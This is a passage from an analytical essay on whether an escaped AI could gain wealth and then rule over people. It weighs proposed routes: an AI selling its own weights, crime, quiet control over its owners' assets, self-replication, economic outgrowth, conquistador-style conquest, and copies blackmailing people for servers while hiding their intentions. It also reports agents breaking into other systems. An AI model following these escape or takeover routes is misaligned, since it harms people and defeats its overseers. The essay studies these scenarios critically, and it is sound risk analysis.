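But a hedge fund is worth a lot partly because of its secret strategies for beating the market, and the employee may know them. Xu and Shulman suggest that an employee who knows them leaves with closer to 10 per cent of the fund's value than 0.01 per cent. Alice is in a similar position. Alpha expects to earn its money from Alice's weights and the hardware and infrastructure to run them, and Alice consists of those weights. Alice could therefore offer them to Beta, a company that wants to enter Alpha's market.

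Xu and Shulman work out what Beta might pay:

price = training cost × (1 to 3) × ½ × Beta's market share

The first bracket is based on their assumption that a monopoly on Alice would be worth one to three times what it cost to train. The half accounts for competition between Alpha and Beta, which would shrink the profits, and they expect Beta to win between 10 and 50 per cent of the market. The lowest figures give $50 billion. They put the top of the range at $1.5 trillion, but the highest figures give only $750 billion, so they seem to have left out either the half for competition or the 50 per cent market share.

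The trillion-dollar training cost is an assumption, defended with an argument from the AI researcher Paul Christiano. If somebody can raise a given sum to train an AI that could take over the world, then six months earlier it was almost certainly worthwhile to spend half as much on one that would merely transform it. Investors who see this coming will bid up the price of researchers and computers until a powerful model returns perhaps 3 times its cost, but not 30 times. They would then be spending a sizeable part of the world's wealth on AI, and a leading model's weights would be worth a correspondingly large amount. If investors are slow to see this, or can't raise the money, the weights could be worth much less.

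In a comment on the essay, Ben Pace questioned the assumption that a competitor would only halve the profits, because two sellers can keep undercutting each other until the price reaches the cost of production. Xu replied that in theory this cost is very low for software, and that he had looked briefly for data on what happens in practice but found none. If Pace is right, Beta should expect little profit and offer little for the weights.

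Beta has other reasons to hesitate. Xu and Shulman mention that customers may distrust a rogue AI and that courts may act against pirated software, although Beta might be in a country where those courts have no power. Beta also can't be sure that Alice won't sell the same weights to a third company. Alice, in turn, may find it hard to make Beta pay once Beta has a copy.

Somebody might also steal the AI's weights, its most valuable possession, since an AI that rents computers has to keep them on machines that someone else controls. In *AI 2027 - Rogue Replication Timeline*, a fictional forecast from 2025, a cloud company notices that some of its customers are probably copies of a very capable AI. The company, or a dishonest employee, extracts the weights and sells access to them on the dark web, and the AI gets none of the money.

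### How long catching up would take

If the AI has to build up its fortune by reinvesting, the time it needs depends on the gap and on the two growth rates:

t = ln(*R*) / ln((1 + *g*₁) / (1 + *g*₂))

Here *t* is the number of years, *R* is how many times richer the firm is at the start, *g*₁ is the AI's yearly growth rate and *g*₂ is the firm's. Xu and Shulman say that the rogue employee, at "a 2x higher yearly growth rate", would catch up with the fund in 13 years. This is correct if the employee's wealth doubles each year relative to the fund's. That means that if the fund grows by 5 per cent a year, the employee's wealth has to grow by 110 per cent a year.

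A commenter called Hoagy read the phrase differently, as returns of 10 per cent against 5 per cent, and estimated 189 years. An exact calculation gives about 198 years.

| Starting gap | Relative wealth doubles every year | Returns of 10% against 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 3.3 years | 49 years |
| 100 times | 6.6 years | 99 years |
| 10,000 times | 13.3 years | 198 years |
| 1,000,000 times | 19.9 years | 297 years |

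The top row is roughly the position of an employee who can turn the fund's secrets into a tenth of its wealth. That helps a lot, but at ordinary returns the employee would still need half a century. So valuable knowledge isn't enough by itself, and the AI's wealth must also grow much faster than its former owner's for years.

Fast growth is easy when the sums are tiny. GPT-6 Astra turned $500 into about 31 times as much in its simulated year. At that rate, it would take less than three years to catch up with a firm that started 10,000 times richer and grew at 5 per cent a year. But one vending machine can sell only a limited number of drinks, and even the strong human strategy would stop at about $63,000. Whether an AI could keep growing large sums quickly depends partly on how fast the whole economy grows.

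### Whether money is the right measure

The most popular objection to Xu and Shulman's argument was that counting resources is the wrong way to think about the contest. Donald Hobson, another commenter, wrote that the argument assumes an agent "has" a definite amount of resources, can increase it only slowly by reinvesting, and can survive sabotage by anybody much poorer. He thinks this is plainly untrue, because people steal from companies and sabotage them, and money that a company officially controls can end up benefiting somebody else. In his most dramatic example, an AI sends the military one carefully written message, and the nuclear missiles then land where the AI wants.

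That example assumes superhuman persuasion, which is in dispute. The ordinary examples are more convincing because poor people do sometimes rob rich companies, and an embezzler can steal from a company without first matching its growth rate.

Daniel Kokotajlo, who has compared such an AI to the conquistadors, agreed with Hobson and pointed out that Alpha still depends on its own copy of Alice. That copy might refuse to work or quietly undermine the company's plans, and if no amount of money could fix this, much of Alpha's wealth would be of little use. The escaped copy could also ignore laws that Alpha has to obey, or try to cause a disaster that leaves both sides equally poor.

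Kokotajlo adds that Alpha might be able to get the government to use force against the escaped copy. That large advantage doesn't appear in Alpha's accounts either, so counting only money can underestimate either side. Someone who rejects the formula's 198 years as irrelevant still has to explain how the AI would win, and can't assume that whatever the count leaves out favours the AI.

### Crime

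An AI can get money without customers by stealing it, and can make its victims pay for its computing. In TechRadar's *Rogue AI agent engages 'Skynet mode'* (2026), researchers at the security company Symantec describe an agent that hijacked other people's AI systems to steal data and mine cryptocurrency, apparently so that each break-in could fund the next. People built this agent and gave it its orders. Symantec hasn't said how many victims it had, so outsiders can't tell whether it covered its costs.

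In *Clarifying types of rogue AI activity*, Sourbut (2026) says that cyberattacks do trillions of dollars of damage a year worldwide. The attackers earn much less than that, just as a burglar may break a $500 window to steal a $50 radio. Sourbut considers the damage largely manageable, because defenders often find weaknesses as soon as attackers do and repair them.

Each theft would also give the victim, a security company and perhaps the police a reason to look for the AI, and cryptocurrency exchanges can freeze stolen money if they recognise it. Crime may therefore work better for getting a first few thousand dollars than for acquiring a large part of the economy, since a fortune that size is hard to hide.

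### Getting control from the owners

The quickest way to control a lot of money is for somebody to hand it over. Luna had $100,000 on its first day, seven times what seven vending machines had sold by August 2025. Hoagy made a similar point about investment. An asset manager such as BlackRock manages trillions of dollars of other people's money, and that total can grow much faster than returns on its own capital would allow. An AI that managed money a little better or more cheaply than its rivals might attract savings in the same way, without having to steal or escape.

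An AI that runs a shop for its owners has about as much control over it as a new manager does. It needs the owners' trust, and it keeps control only as long as they allow it. Luna, for example, is an AI that runs a shop owned by Andon Labs, which also formally employs the staff. News Anyway's *Luna AI Firing Decision Exposes the Passivity Problem at AI-Run Stores* (2026) describes a monitoring system that compares Luna's actions with its instructions and alerts the company if Luna breaks the rules. When an employee had been late for 17 of 23 shifts, Luna did nothing for months because it had lost track of its own attendance policy. It recommended dismissal only after Andon Labs prompted it to search its memory, and people at the company reviewed the decision and carried it out.

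This could change gradually. Owners who check every decision lose much of the benefit of having an AI, and they will probably check less if it does well for a few years. Competitors who check even less may make more money. In September 2026 Andon Labs launched Pion, which has a waiting list and lets other people give AI agents a company to run, with access to email, telephones and banking.

Of the five routes, this one seems the most likely to give AI control of very large sums, because each transfer is legal and the owner expects to gain from it. It is also the easiest to reverse early on, since an owner can cancel a card or change a password. If the AI stays obedient, the owner gets rich. The AI itself acquires wealth this way only if the owner can no longer take the assets back or no longer notices what the AI does with them.

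### Rogue copies, expected and actual

An AI that earns enough to rent more computers could run more copies of itself, and the copies could earn too. METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, described this risk in 2024 and found no decisive barrier to such agents becoming very numerous. In 2025 Black, Cooper Stickland and colleagues published RepliBench, a set of tests for the skills involved, including obtaining resources. They judged that the five leading models they tested were not yet a credible threat, but could already do many of the necessary tasks and were improving quickly.

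The *Rogue Replication Timeline* gives a dated forecast of this. Somebody releases a sufficiently capable AI for anyone to download in mid-2026, and about 100,000 rogue copies are running by November. About 70 per cent of them do nothing but earn money, legally or illegally. They are the majority partly because the people who launched them gave them starting money, and partly because the copies that earn most can afford to multiply fastest. Another 20 per cent wage cyberwarfare for governments, and only 3 per cent set out to do harm for its own sake. By early 2027 there are about a million rogue copies, even though governments have begun to make cloud companies check who their customers are.

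November 2026 has passed without any sign of such a population. In October 2026, Sourbut wrote that AI agents had already escaped their developers' confinement and broken into other people's systems, but that a full escape was still hypothetical. A few well-hidden copies might have gone unnoticed, but 100,000, mostly earning money and often breaking the law, would be hard to miss.

Even the break-outs can be interpreted less alarmingly. In the best-known case, in July 2026, OpenAI's agents got into Hugging Face's servers. Vishal Misra, a computer scientist at Columbia University, told the Associated Press that the agents did exactly what their training had taught them to do, and that the security around them was extremely lax. Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade of the security company SentinelOne blamed negligence. On this view, the agents were pursuing goals that people had given them, which is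 quite different from an AI acting on its own behalf.

However, the ability to spread has arrived roughly on the forecast's schedule. Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, found that AI agents, including some that anyone can download, could copy a working model onto deliberately vulnerable machines in a laboratory, and that the copies could do the same. AI agents still lack a reliable income. An AI that loses money on every business it starts can't run a second copy unless it steals the computing power or someone else pays for it.

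The developers have meanwhile relaxed their own rules about this ability. According to Air and colleagues, Anthropic once treated it as a trigger for stricter safeguards, but its 2026 policy no longer lists it as one. OpenAI has moved it to a category of abilities that it studies but that don't delay a model's release.

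## Whether an early lead grows into most of the world's output

Step 3 requires the AI's share of the world's output to keep rising until it produces most of it, so getting rich isn't enough. Exponential growth, which is growth at a constant percentage rate, leaves shares unchanged if everybody grows at the same rate. Suppose one country produces 60 units of output a year, the rest of the world produces 40, and both grow by 3 per cent a year. After 15 years they produce about 93 and 62 units, and the country's share is still 60 per cent.

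Tom Davidson, in Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), asks what would happen if growth became superexponential, meaning that the growth rate itself keeps rising. A richer economy can't quickly produce more workers today, but after AGI it could spend its output on computers and robots that do the work, then spend what they produce on more of them. A country that outgrew everyone else this way could gain a decisive strategic advantage without attacking anybody. Davidson calls the essay speculative and notes that most economists don't expect AGI to speed up growth very much.

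He uses this equation:

*Y*(*t*) = *Y*₀ / (1 − *k* · *Y*₀ · *t*)

Here *Y*₀ is a country's starting output, *t* is the number of years, and *k* sets how strongly output feeds back into growth. The growth rate at any moment is *k* times current output, so the bigger economy grows faster. With *k* = 0.001 and the same starting outputs as before, the leader initially grows at 6 per cent a year and the rest at 4 per cent.

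| Years | Leader's output | Rest of the world | Leader's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 40 | 60% |
| 5 | 86 | 50 | 63% |
| 10 | 150 | 67 | 69% |
| 15 | 600 | 100 | 86% |
| 16 | 1,500 | 111 | 93% |

The lead grows slowly for a decade and then quickly. The formula gives the leader infinite output after 16.7 years, so it must stop holding before then. The rest of the world follows the same curve, 8.3 years behind. If growth levelled off for lack of energy or new inventions, the rest of the world would catch up 8.3 years later, unless the leader had used that time to stop them.

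Davidson thinks output would eventually have to double every couple of years for one country to end up with nearly all of it. He finds it plausible that AI labour and factories could double in weeks once technology approaches its limits.

### Trade and self-sufficiency

Davidson then considers four objections, beginning with trade. Countries that trade freely grow together, so their growth depends on the size of the whole trading bloc. The United States produces about a quarter of world output. If all other countries traded with each other and the US stayed out, its share would fall from 25 per cent to under 5 per cent in 12 years under the equation with *k* = 0.001. A country therefore needs to start with more than half of world output to outgrow everybody else.

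Davidson thinks the US could come to produce most of the world's output by leading in AI. Britain's share of world output rose eightfold during the industrial revolution, and he says a similar rise would put the US at about 70 per cent. The US share can't rise eightfold from 25 per cent, but if the ratio of US output to everyone else's rose eightfold, from 1:3 to 8:3, the US share would be 73 per cent. This is an extrapolation from a single case. The US and its allies already produce over half of the world's output, so as a bloc they wouldn't need such a rise.

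The next objection is that no country can make everything it needs. Advanced chips, for example, depend on machines from the Dutch company ASML and on many other steps in different countries. Davidson imagines that the US has passed 50 per cent of world output and suddenly stops trading, which cuts output everywhere to a third of its previous level. The US would still produce more than half of the total and be on course to outgrow the rest. It could also threaten to stop trading to negotiate a deal that preserved its lead, or withdraw from trade gradually. He adds that a few weeks of slower growth may seem worth accepting for dominance.

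That depends on how fast the economy is already growing. In his equation, an economy that loses two-thirds of its output needs 2/*g* years to recover, where *g* is its yearly growth rate before the loss. At 6 per cent, recovery takes 33 years. If output was doubling every week, recovery takes about three weeks. So a leader that cuts off trade early faces a long recovery, while one that waits until recovery would be quick gives its rivals years to learn from its products. The leader might also lose more than the others, if they control more of the steps it can't do without.

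### Copying

Davidson thinks the most serious objection is technological diffusion, the spread of inventions from the leader to others by copying, trade, hiring or theft. Copying something is usually easier than inventing it. Japan and China grew much faster than the US for decades partly because they could adopt technology that already existed. The same happens in AI. When OpenAI announced its o1 model, it published a graph showing that the model did better with more computing time per question, and Davidson thinks this alone made similar systems much easier to build. Competitors can also buy access to a model and train their own on its answers, or buy a robot and take it apart to see how it works.

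A government could try to stop this, but it would have to forbid its companies from making profitable sales, which Davidson expects to be very large. AGI would give the US plenty of thinking, but most of the world's workers, factories and raw materials are elsewhere. A superintelligent AI built in America might tell workers in Germany how to turn an existing factory into one that makes advanced robots. If several American companies competed for the contract, the Germans might keep most of the gains. The robots would also be in Germany and could build the next generation there.

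He sees two situations in which a leader might make the effort anyway. A small group could seize power in the US and use obedient AIs to run the government and the economy, which would let it block any trade it wanted to. Or the US and its allies could extend their controls on chip exports to outgrow authoritarian countries. A Chinese-led bloc could do the same to the US and its allies.

The last objection is that forming one bloc sets a precedent for forming another within it. If 51 people out of 100 with equal wealth can form a bloc and outgrow the other 49, then 26 of the 51 can later do the same to the remaining 25. People who foresee this may prefer not to form the first bloc. Davidson doesn't find this objection very convincing, because a shared ideology could hold a bloc together, and a national government can stop half of its own economy from breaking away.

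He tentatively concludes that the leading AI country could probably outgrow the rest of the world, but only with a concerted effort to stop technology from spreading. He doesn't know whether any country will make that effort, or how hard it would be. This conclusion is much weaker than the claim in step 3 that the leader's share will grow whatever others do.

### Whether a lead of months is enough

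Kokotajlo thinks Davidson overrates copying. Engineers need months or years to dissect a product and work out how to make it. If AI made the leader's research 100 times faster, a six-month lead would equal 50 years of progress at the old speed, and anything the engineers copied would be out of date. Spies would also learn less, because hardly any humans would know the secrets.

Davidson answered that followers would have AI too. If AI makes inventing 100 times faster, it should speed up copying about as much, since a copier does similar work and starts with more clues. Kokotajlo replied that this holds only if the follower's AI is about as good as the leader's, and an AI six months behind might be far slower. Davidson accepted that this could keep followers from catching up, at least while AI was still improving very fast.

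The rest of their disagreement is mostly about factories. Once AI stops improving so quickly, followers will have systems nearly as good as the leader's. The leader stays ahead only if it has built more than half of the world's useful machinery by then. A country that starts with a quarter has to triple its machinery relative to everyone else's, which takes 1.6 doublings. If its machinery doubles every three months and the rest of the world's barely grows, that takes less than five months, just inside a six-month lead, but at one doubling a year it takes 19 months. Kokotajlo thinks that even a small country might manage it. A country that starts with 1 per cent would need 6.6 doublings, or about one every four weeks to finish within six months.

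Davidson estimates a doubling time of about a year immediately after AGI, though he finds faster doubling more plausible if AI has first greatly improved itself. He also points out that a company like ASML could refuse to help the leader and wait six months for a rival with a better offer. Kokotajlo expects the leader to overcome such a refusal by buying the company, hacking it or hiring away its staff. Nobody has good evidence about how fast robots could build factories that build robots, so neither can settle the matter.

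Kokotajlo has also explained why a lead in months is hard to keep. In *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (2019), he argued that one project could gain a decisive strategic advantage even if AI progress was gradual. He reasoned that a 30-year lead in technology has probably been enough for world domination since the industrial revolution, so if progress became 10 to 100 times faster, a lead of 0.3 to 3 years should be enough. He later withdrew part of this argument in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* because he had confused a lead in ideas with a lead in time.

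He compares two projects to identical cars joining a motorway three seconds apart. The distance between them grows as they accelerate, but the second car stays three seconds behind, just as the rest of the world in the table stays 8.3 years behind. If 90 per cent of the leader's new ideas come from public discoveries that everyone can use, those discoveries act like a strong wind pushing both cars, and the gap in seconds shrinks quickly. A project that produces only a small part of the world's progress will therefore lose most of its lead as progress speeds up. Kokotajlo still thinks that one company doing about 30 per cent of the important research at the start would probably be enough.

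### Energy from space

A country could also get ahead by taking resources that nobody has claimed. Less than a billionth of the Sun's energy reaches the Earth, so whoever collected the rest could have far more energy than everyone on Earth combined.

Capturing the Sun's energy would change countries' shares only if they claimed it out of proportion to their output. If they claim it in proportion, a country with 60 per cent of output gets 60 per cent of the energy and keeps its share. If the first to arrive can take nearly everything, the same country might end up with over 90 per cent. Other countries could anticipate this and try to prevent it. Davidson leaves open which outcome is more likely.

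But even a proportional division could make a temporary lead permanent. Suppose the leader reaches 90 per cent of world output because its technology is ahead. On Earth alone, its technology would eventually stop improving and the others would catch up. But if it claims 90 per cent of the solar system while it is ahead, the others could later match its technology and still have only a tenth of the energy. This is the best answer to the objection that followers are only a few years behind, though it assumes the leader can keep defending its claim.

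### A single company

Davidson also thinks it is unlikely but "strikingly plausible" that one company could outgrow everyone else. The company would need a monopoly on the best AI, which it might get by being the first to automate its own research and then buying most of the world's AI chips. Then, before a rival caught up, it would have to acquire more machines, buildings and other physical capital than everyone else combined.

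To control most of the world's physical capital, a private company with a monopoly on AGI would need capital that reproduces itself, such as robots that build robots. The world's physical capital is worth about $400 trillion, so spending even $1 trillion a year would buy only 0.25% of it annually. If the company started with $1 trillion of self-reproducing capital and doubled it every month, it would have $512 trillion after nine months. With the one-year doubling time that Davidson expects just after AGI, reaching $400 trillion would take almost nine years, and catching up would take even longer if the rest of the world's capital was growing too. The company would have to keep its monopoly all that time, and governments would have to let it build an industrial base larger than any country's.

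A monopoly looks doubtful so far. In Krugman's *bubbel trubbel* (2026), a recorded conversation, the economist Jason Furman observes that people switch between AI models more easily than between search engines or social networks. If you tell Claude that its bills are too high, he says, it will suggest ChatGPT and help you move your files. This is a good reason to doubt that a company could keep its customers by habit alone. Easy switching matters less if a company gets far ahead and uses its best model only for its own work.

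### What RAND's simulations found

Davidson's equation leaves out copying, the very thing he thinks might stop the leader. Sytsma (2026), in *Decisive Economic Advantage*, a report for the research organisation RAND, includes it in a model with a leader and a follower, which can be countries or blocs. The model follows three gaps between them: Δ*x*, how much better the leader's AI is; Δ*z*, how much more widely it uses AI; and Δ*h*, how much more computing hardware it has. All are logarithms of ratios. Once the leader's initial head start has worn off, they change like this:

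- Change in Δ*x* per year = λₓ·Δ*x* + β·Δ*z*
- Change in Δ*z* per year = ρ·Δ*x* + λ_z·Δ*z*, minus a penalty if Δ*z* is larger than Δ*h*
- Change in Δ*h* per year = μ·Δ*y* + λ_h·Δ*h*

Δ*y* is the gap in income. Each λ is the rate at which a gap grows or closes on its own. A negative λ means the gap closes as the follower copies and invests, and at −0.14 it halves in about five years. β is how much a bloc improves its AI by using it, ρ is how much improvements in AI widen its use, and μ is how much extra income adds to hardware. If hardware is scarce, Δ*h* replaces Δ*z* in the equation for Δ*x*, because a bloc can't learn from AI it lacks the hardware to run.

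If λₓ is positive, better AI speeds up AI research so much that the gap in quality grows on its own. Sytsma calls this an intelligence explosion.

But a lead can grow even when copying works. With enough hardware, it grows if β·ρ exceeds λₓ·λ_z. Suppose both λs are −0.2, so their product is 0.04. If β and ρ are each 0.1, their product is 0.01 and the lead fades. If they are each 0.3, their product is 0.09 and the lead grows, because using AI improves it faster than the follower can copy it.

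When hardware is scarce, the leader can keep pulling away by spending its extra income on more hardware. With fast investment, this happens if β·μ is larger than λₓ·(λ_h + μ). With both λs at −0.2 again, a μ of 0.1, comparable to a wartime mobilisation, requires a β above 0.2. A μ of 0.036, which corresponds to spending 3.6 per cent of GDP a year on AI infrastructure, requires a β above 0.9, near the top of the range Sytsma considers. Brookings' *The $10 trillion question* gives a projected average of about that share of GDP for the US from 2025 to 2032, or $10.3 trillion in all. So even a historic building boom would barely start this loop, unless copying was slower than in the example.

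Nobody knows the true values, so Sytsma drew 4,000 random combinations and ran each for 20 simulated years. In 21 per cent of runs, the lead was the kind that fades. In 51 per cent, the leader became at least 100 times richer than the follower, which requires it to grow about 26 percentage points faster every year. In the remaining 28 per cent, the lead grew slowly, and the leader was on average 30 per cent richer after 20 years. A longer head start made extreme outcomes more common. When investment responded quickly, a three-month head start led to a hundredfold gap in 46 per cent of runs, and a two-year head start did so in 62 per cent.

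The 51 per cent mostly reflects the range of values that Sytsma chose for λₓ, though it sounds like a probability. The draws ran evenly from −0.3 to 0.5, so about five-eighths of the runs had a positive λₓ, which builds in an intelligence explosion. Of the 2,024 runs that reached a hundredfold gap, 1,942 had a positive λₓ. The gap therefore appeared in roughly 78 per cent of the runs with a positive λₓ and 5 per cent of the runs with a negative one. The top of the range is a rough guess. It assumes that automated research makes software progress four times faster, that half of this progress matters for the quality of AI in general, and that a quarter of the speed-up stays with the leader. The 5 per cent is the more relevant figure for someone who doubts that AI can improve itself faster than others can copy it.

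The follower's chances of stopping the leader also depend on λₓ. Sytsma let the follower react once the leader was five times richer, for example by restricting the leader's access to chips and supply chains. Among runs that would otherwise have reached a hundredfold gap, the strongest reaction prevented it in 93 per cent of those without an intelligence explosion, but in only 12 per cent of those with one. In a shorter article, also called *Decisive Economic Advantage*, Sytsma gives the median time to a hundredfold gap as about 10 years with an intelligence explosion and 14.5 years without. The fastest run took about three years.

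Sytsma explicitly denies that economic dominance is inevitable. The model leaves out other countries that could side with the follower. It also leaves out trade in goods between the two blocs, although trade is one of the main ways Davidson expects technology to spread. It assumes that AGI can fully replace human workers and stays under human control.

### Growth in 2026

If growth had become superexponential, its rate would be rising. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent* reports that US output per hour rose 2.1 per cent in the year to the third quarter of 2026. According to The Tribune's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026), productivity has grown by 2.2 per cent a year since the end of 2019, compared with 1.5 per cent a year from 2007 to 2019. So the past year's growth was about average for the period since 2019. Growth in the third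 quarter alone was faster, at an annual rate of 3.6 per cent, but quarterly figures vary a lot.

AI probably didn't cause most of the faster growth since 2019. In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, a Federal Reserve staff paper, Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) find that AI's effect on national productivity has been small so far, and that the faster growth mostly began before generative AI. They still think large and lasting effects are likely.

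Building data centres has had a modest effect too. In *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, Furman (2026) used the Federal Reserve's model of the US economy to estimate that the buildout has raised GDP by about 0.3 per cent, or 0.6 per cent with the accompanying stock market boom. These figures leave out any gains from using AI, which he calls "debatable and not large". He assumes that the US imports about 75 per cent of what the extra spending buys. Much of the boost to production therefore goes to the countries that make the equipment, which fits Davidson's point that a leader in AI still relies on other people's factories.

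AI research has changed much faster. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* includes an index of how much of the company's research and development AI does. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Claude led 26 per cent of the work in August 2026, up from less than 1 per cent in February. AI either led or worked closely with people in more than 90 per cent of the work, but it didn't yet work fully on its own in any area Anthropic measured.

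This is the closest the 2026 figures come to evidence about λₓ. It shows who does the work but gives little indication of how much faster the work goes. That speedup could still depend on how many chips are available for experiments. A positive λₓ also requires the leader to keep its gains from spreading, which a lab can't do if its rivals automate their research at the same time. Ordinary growth statistics would reveal an intelligence explosion only late, because AI could improve a great deal inside a few companies before it built many factories.

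### When the leader is an AI

Davidson and Sytsma write about countries and companies that people run. A country's output includes whatever people or machines produce there, no matter who owns the factories. An AI has no territory, so its share is what it owns plus what it controls for owners who can no longer take it back.

An AI could therefore do almost all the work in the richest country and hold none of the wealth. In Sytsma's model, capital earns 30 per cent of income and labour earns 70 per cent. As AI replaces people, labour's share goes to whoever owns or runs the AI. The Tribune reports that labour's share of US output fell to 53 per cent in the third quarter of 2026, the lowest since records began in 1947. Whatever caused the fall, the money went to business owners, not to software.

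Superexponential growth could let a large leader pull away, but it would also make it harder for a rogue AI that starts small to keep up. If the AI produces 1 unit and the rest of the world produces 99, then with *k* = 0.001 the AI's output grows at first by 0.1 per cent a year, while the rest of the world's grows by 9.9 per cent. To keep up, the AI would need a *k* 99 times larger, perhaps because it reinvests everything and has much better technology.

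An AI would have a much better chance if it gained control of a country or company that was already ahead. Kokotajlo usually imagines AIs first taking over the corporation that built or bought them, and the corporation then gaining control of the government. Davidson describes a small group that seizes power and relies on obedient AIs to run the country. If those AIs stopped obeying, the group would already have given them control of everything they needed.

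Once in charge, an AI might be better than people at keeping its technology to itself. Davidson expects a company to coordinate better than a country, and copies of one AI with the same goal might coordinate better still. They would have no competing exporters to restrain, and less reason to fear that half of them would later break away. But until they could run enough mines and factories themselves, they would need people and machines in other countries. They would have to either sell their work abroad and risk teaching their rivals, or keep it at home and grow more slowly.

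## How wealth and skill become rule over people

Property is a legal claim, and its value depends on courts and police enforcing it. In 2003 Mikhail Khodorkovsky was the richest man in Russia and ran one of its largest oil companies. Police arrested him that October, he spent ten years in prison, and a state-owned company ended up with most of the business. An AI that owned most of the world's factories would be just as vulnerable while people still ran the courts, the police and the armies. Governments could freeze its accounts, cancel its titles or cut off its electricity. So even if an AI got rich in the way steps 1 to 3 describe, step 4 would need a separate argument.

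Companies have occasionally used their wealth to rule people. The East India Company, a trading firm with shareholders in London, raised its own army, defeated the ruler of Bengal in 1757 and was soon collecting taxes from millions of people. But it depended on the British state and had too few soldiers to defy it. Britain took over the company's territories in 1858 after a large rebellion.

An AI could escape the law by defeating the people who enforce it or by gradually taking over their jobs. It could also obey owners who use it to seize power. These routes can overlap, but they call for different defences and leave different people or machines in charge. The workshop report *AI National Security Scenarios* lists the gradual displacement of people from decisions and global tyranny as separate risks for governments to prepare for.

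### Beating a stronger opponent

An AI wouldn't need most of the world's resources if it could defeat the people who hold them. Kokotajlo's *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover* describes three European commanders who did something similar in the early sixteenth century.

Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in April 1519 with about 500 men, 13 horses and a few cannons, intending to conquer an Aztec empire of several million people. He got into its capital, Tenochtitlán, by asking to see the emperor, then took him hostage and gave orders through him. When the Spanish governor sent a force twice the size of his to arrest him, Cortés defeated it and recruited the survivors. The Aztecs later besieged the Spaniards, who killed the emperor and fought their way out with heavy losses. In May 1521 Cortés came back with about 1,000 Spaniards and between 80,000 and 200,000 local allies,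 and defeated the Aztecs.

Francisco Pizarro had 168 soldiers when he reached the Inca empire in 1532, during a civil war and a plague. He promised the emperor peace, ambushed him, and ruled through him and later through puppet emperors. Afonso de Albuquerque usually had about a thousand Portuguese soldiers, but by 1513 he had seized strategic ports around the Indian Ocean, even though his enemies had more cannons in several battles.

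Kokotajlo concludes that a small force can sometimes conquer a large part of the world with only moderately better technology and cunning. He doubts that weapons alone explain it. If Cortés had given his equipment to 500 local warriors and trained them, they probably wouldn't have conquered Mexico, although they knew the country far better. He guesses that the Europeans succeeded partly because they had practice. The Portuguese had been taking ports along the African coast for a century, and Pizarro could copy Cortés. The Europeans knew which promises they could break, while the Aztec and Inca emperors badly misjudged them.

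No AI has practice at conquering the world, but Kokotajlo thinks greater intelligence might be just as useful as experience. An AI might not need new weapons either, since better software for drones, hacking, military intelligence and propaganda might be enough. He isn't a historian, and he offers his historical cases as suggestive rather than conclusive.

The usual objection is that disease helped the conquerors. Macmillan's *Spaniards Conquer Indian Empires*, from a history textbook, attributes the fall of Tenochtitlán as much to smallpox as to Spanish arms and strategy. Kokotajlo replies that smallpox arrived only after Cortés had fled the city, and that it killed his allies too. He also points out, correctly, that Afonso had no help from disease, but Afonso took ports, not whole empires, so his success supports a more modest conclusion.

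Cortés's allies are a bigger problem for the comparison. Spaniards made up only about 1 per cent of the attacking army in the final assault. The Aztecs had between 80,000 and 300,000 warriors, so the two armies were roughly similar in size, and Cortés's main achievement was assembling his. Macmillan's *Spanish Conquest of the Aztec and Inca Empires* also lists divisions within the empires among the causes historians give, along with the conquistadors' boldness, firepower and horses.

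An AI that followed this example would need many people to fight or work for it, whether or not they knew whom they were serving. Kokotajlo accepts this. He suggests imagining a war between people with AI advisers and people without them, in which the side with advisers wins but the AIs end up giving the orders. The Spanish did something similar to Cortés's allies, later breaking their treaties with them and ruling them too.

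Conquering armies are also harder to supply than they used to be. A reader asked Kokotajlo why small groups don't take over countries more often today, and another reader answered that armies before guns could live off the enemy's countryside. An AI needs chips and steady electricity, and it has to protect the people who produce them until it can do so itself. Its opponents may also have time to learn. After American warships arrived in 1853, Japan rebuilt its army and industry within a few decades and stayed independent. An AI would therefore have good reason to hide its intentions for as long as possible.

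In Cold Takes' *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, Holden Karnofsky relies on numbers instead of cunning. He asks what would happen if AIs with merely human skills worked together to overthrow humanity, and leaves aside why they would want to. Training an AI takes far more computing power than running it, so a company that has just trained one can use the same computers to run a huge number of copies:

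copies running for a year = computation used in training ÷ computation one copy uses in a year

Suppose that training takes 10³⁰ operations and that each copy uses 10¹⁴ operations a second, or about 3 × 10²¹ a year. With as much computation as training took, the company could run roughly 300 million copies for a year. If each copy needed 100 times as much computation to think well, the company could run only 3 million.

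Karnofsky estimates that there could be several hundred million copies of the AI. That is over 100 times the number of people in the US armed forces, including reserves, and 5 to 10 per cent of the world's working-age population. The copies could then earn money to rent more computers and find ways to run more copies on each one.

People could switch those computers off, so the AIs would first need somewhere safe to run. Karnofsky expects them to behave well while they look for a "headquarters". They might persuade or blackmail people into renting servers for them, or fake their activity on a company's machines so they seem to be working for it. They might also make a deal with a government. Once they had enough weapons and human allies, other countries might hesitate to attack them, as countries now hesitate to attack many small states.

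This is a plausible account of what a united population of AIs could do, but it assumes that they would be united. Defenders would have AI too, but Karnofsky replies that a balance of power won't protect people if the AIs on every side cooperate against them. The argument therefore depends mainly on whether they would cooperate. Claude Opus 5 broke truces in the vending simulation, which is some evidence that they wouldn't, although the simulation made the agents competitors. Copies of a single model might cooperate more. If they do, the danger is greatest where one company's model does most of the work.

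The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor object to an earlier step in the argument. In *AI as Normal Technology*, they distinguish capability from power and argue that human power comes from tools rather than raw intelligence. People today are hardly cleverer than their ancestors of 10,000 years ago, but they can move a hill with diggers and explosives. An AI's power would likewise depend on its tools and permissions, which people can limit by ordinary means such as audits, monitoring, automatic cut-offs and giving each system only the access it needs. Narayanan and Kapoor expect more and more human jobs to consist of controlling AI.

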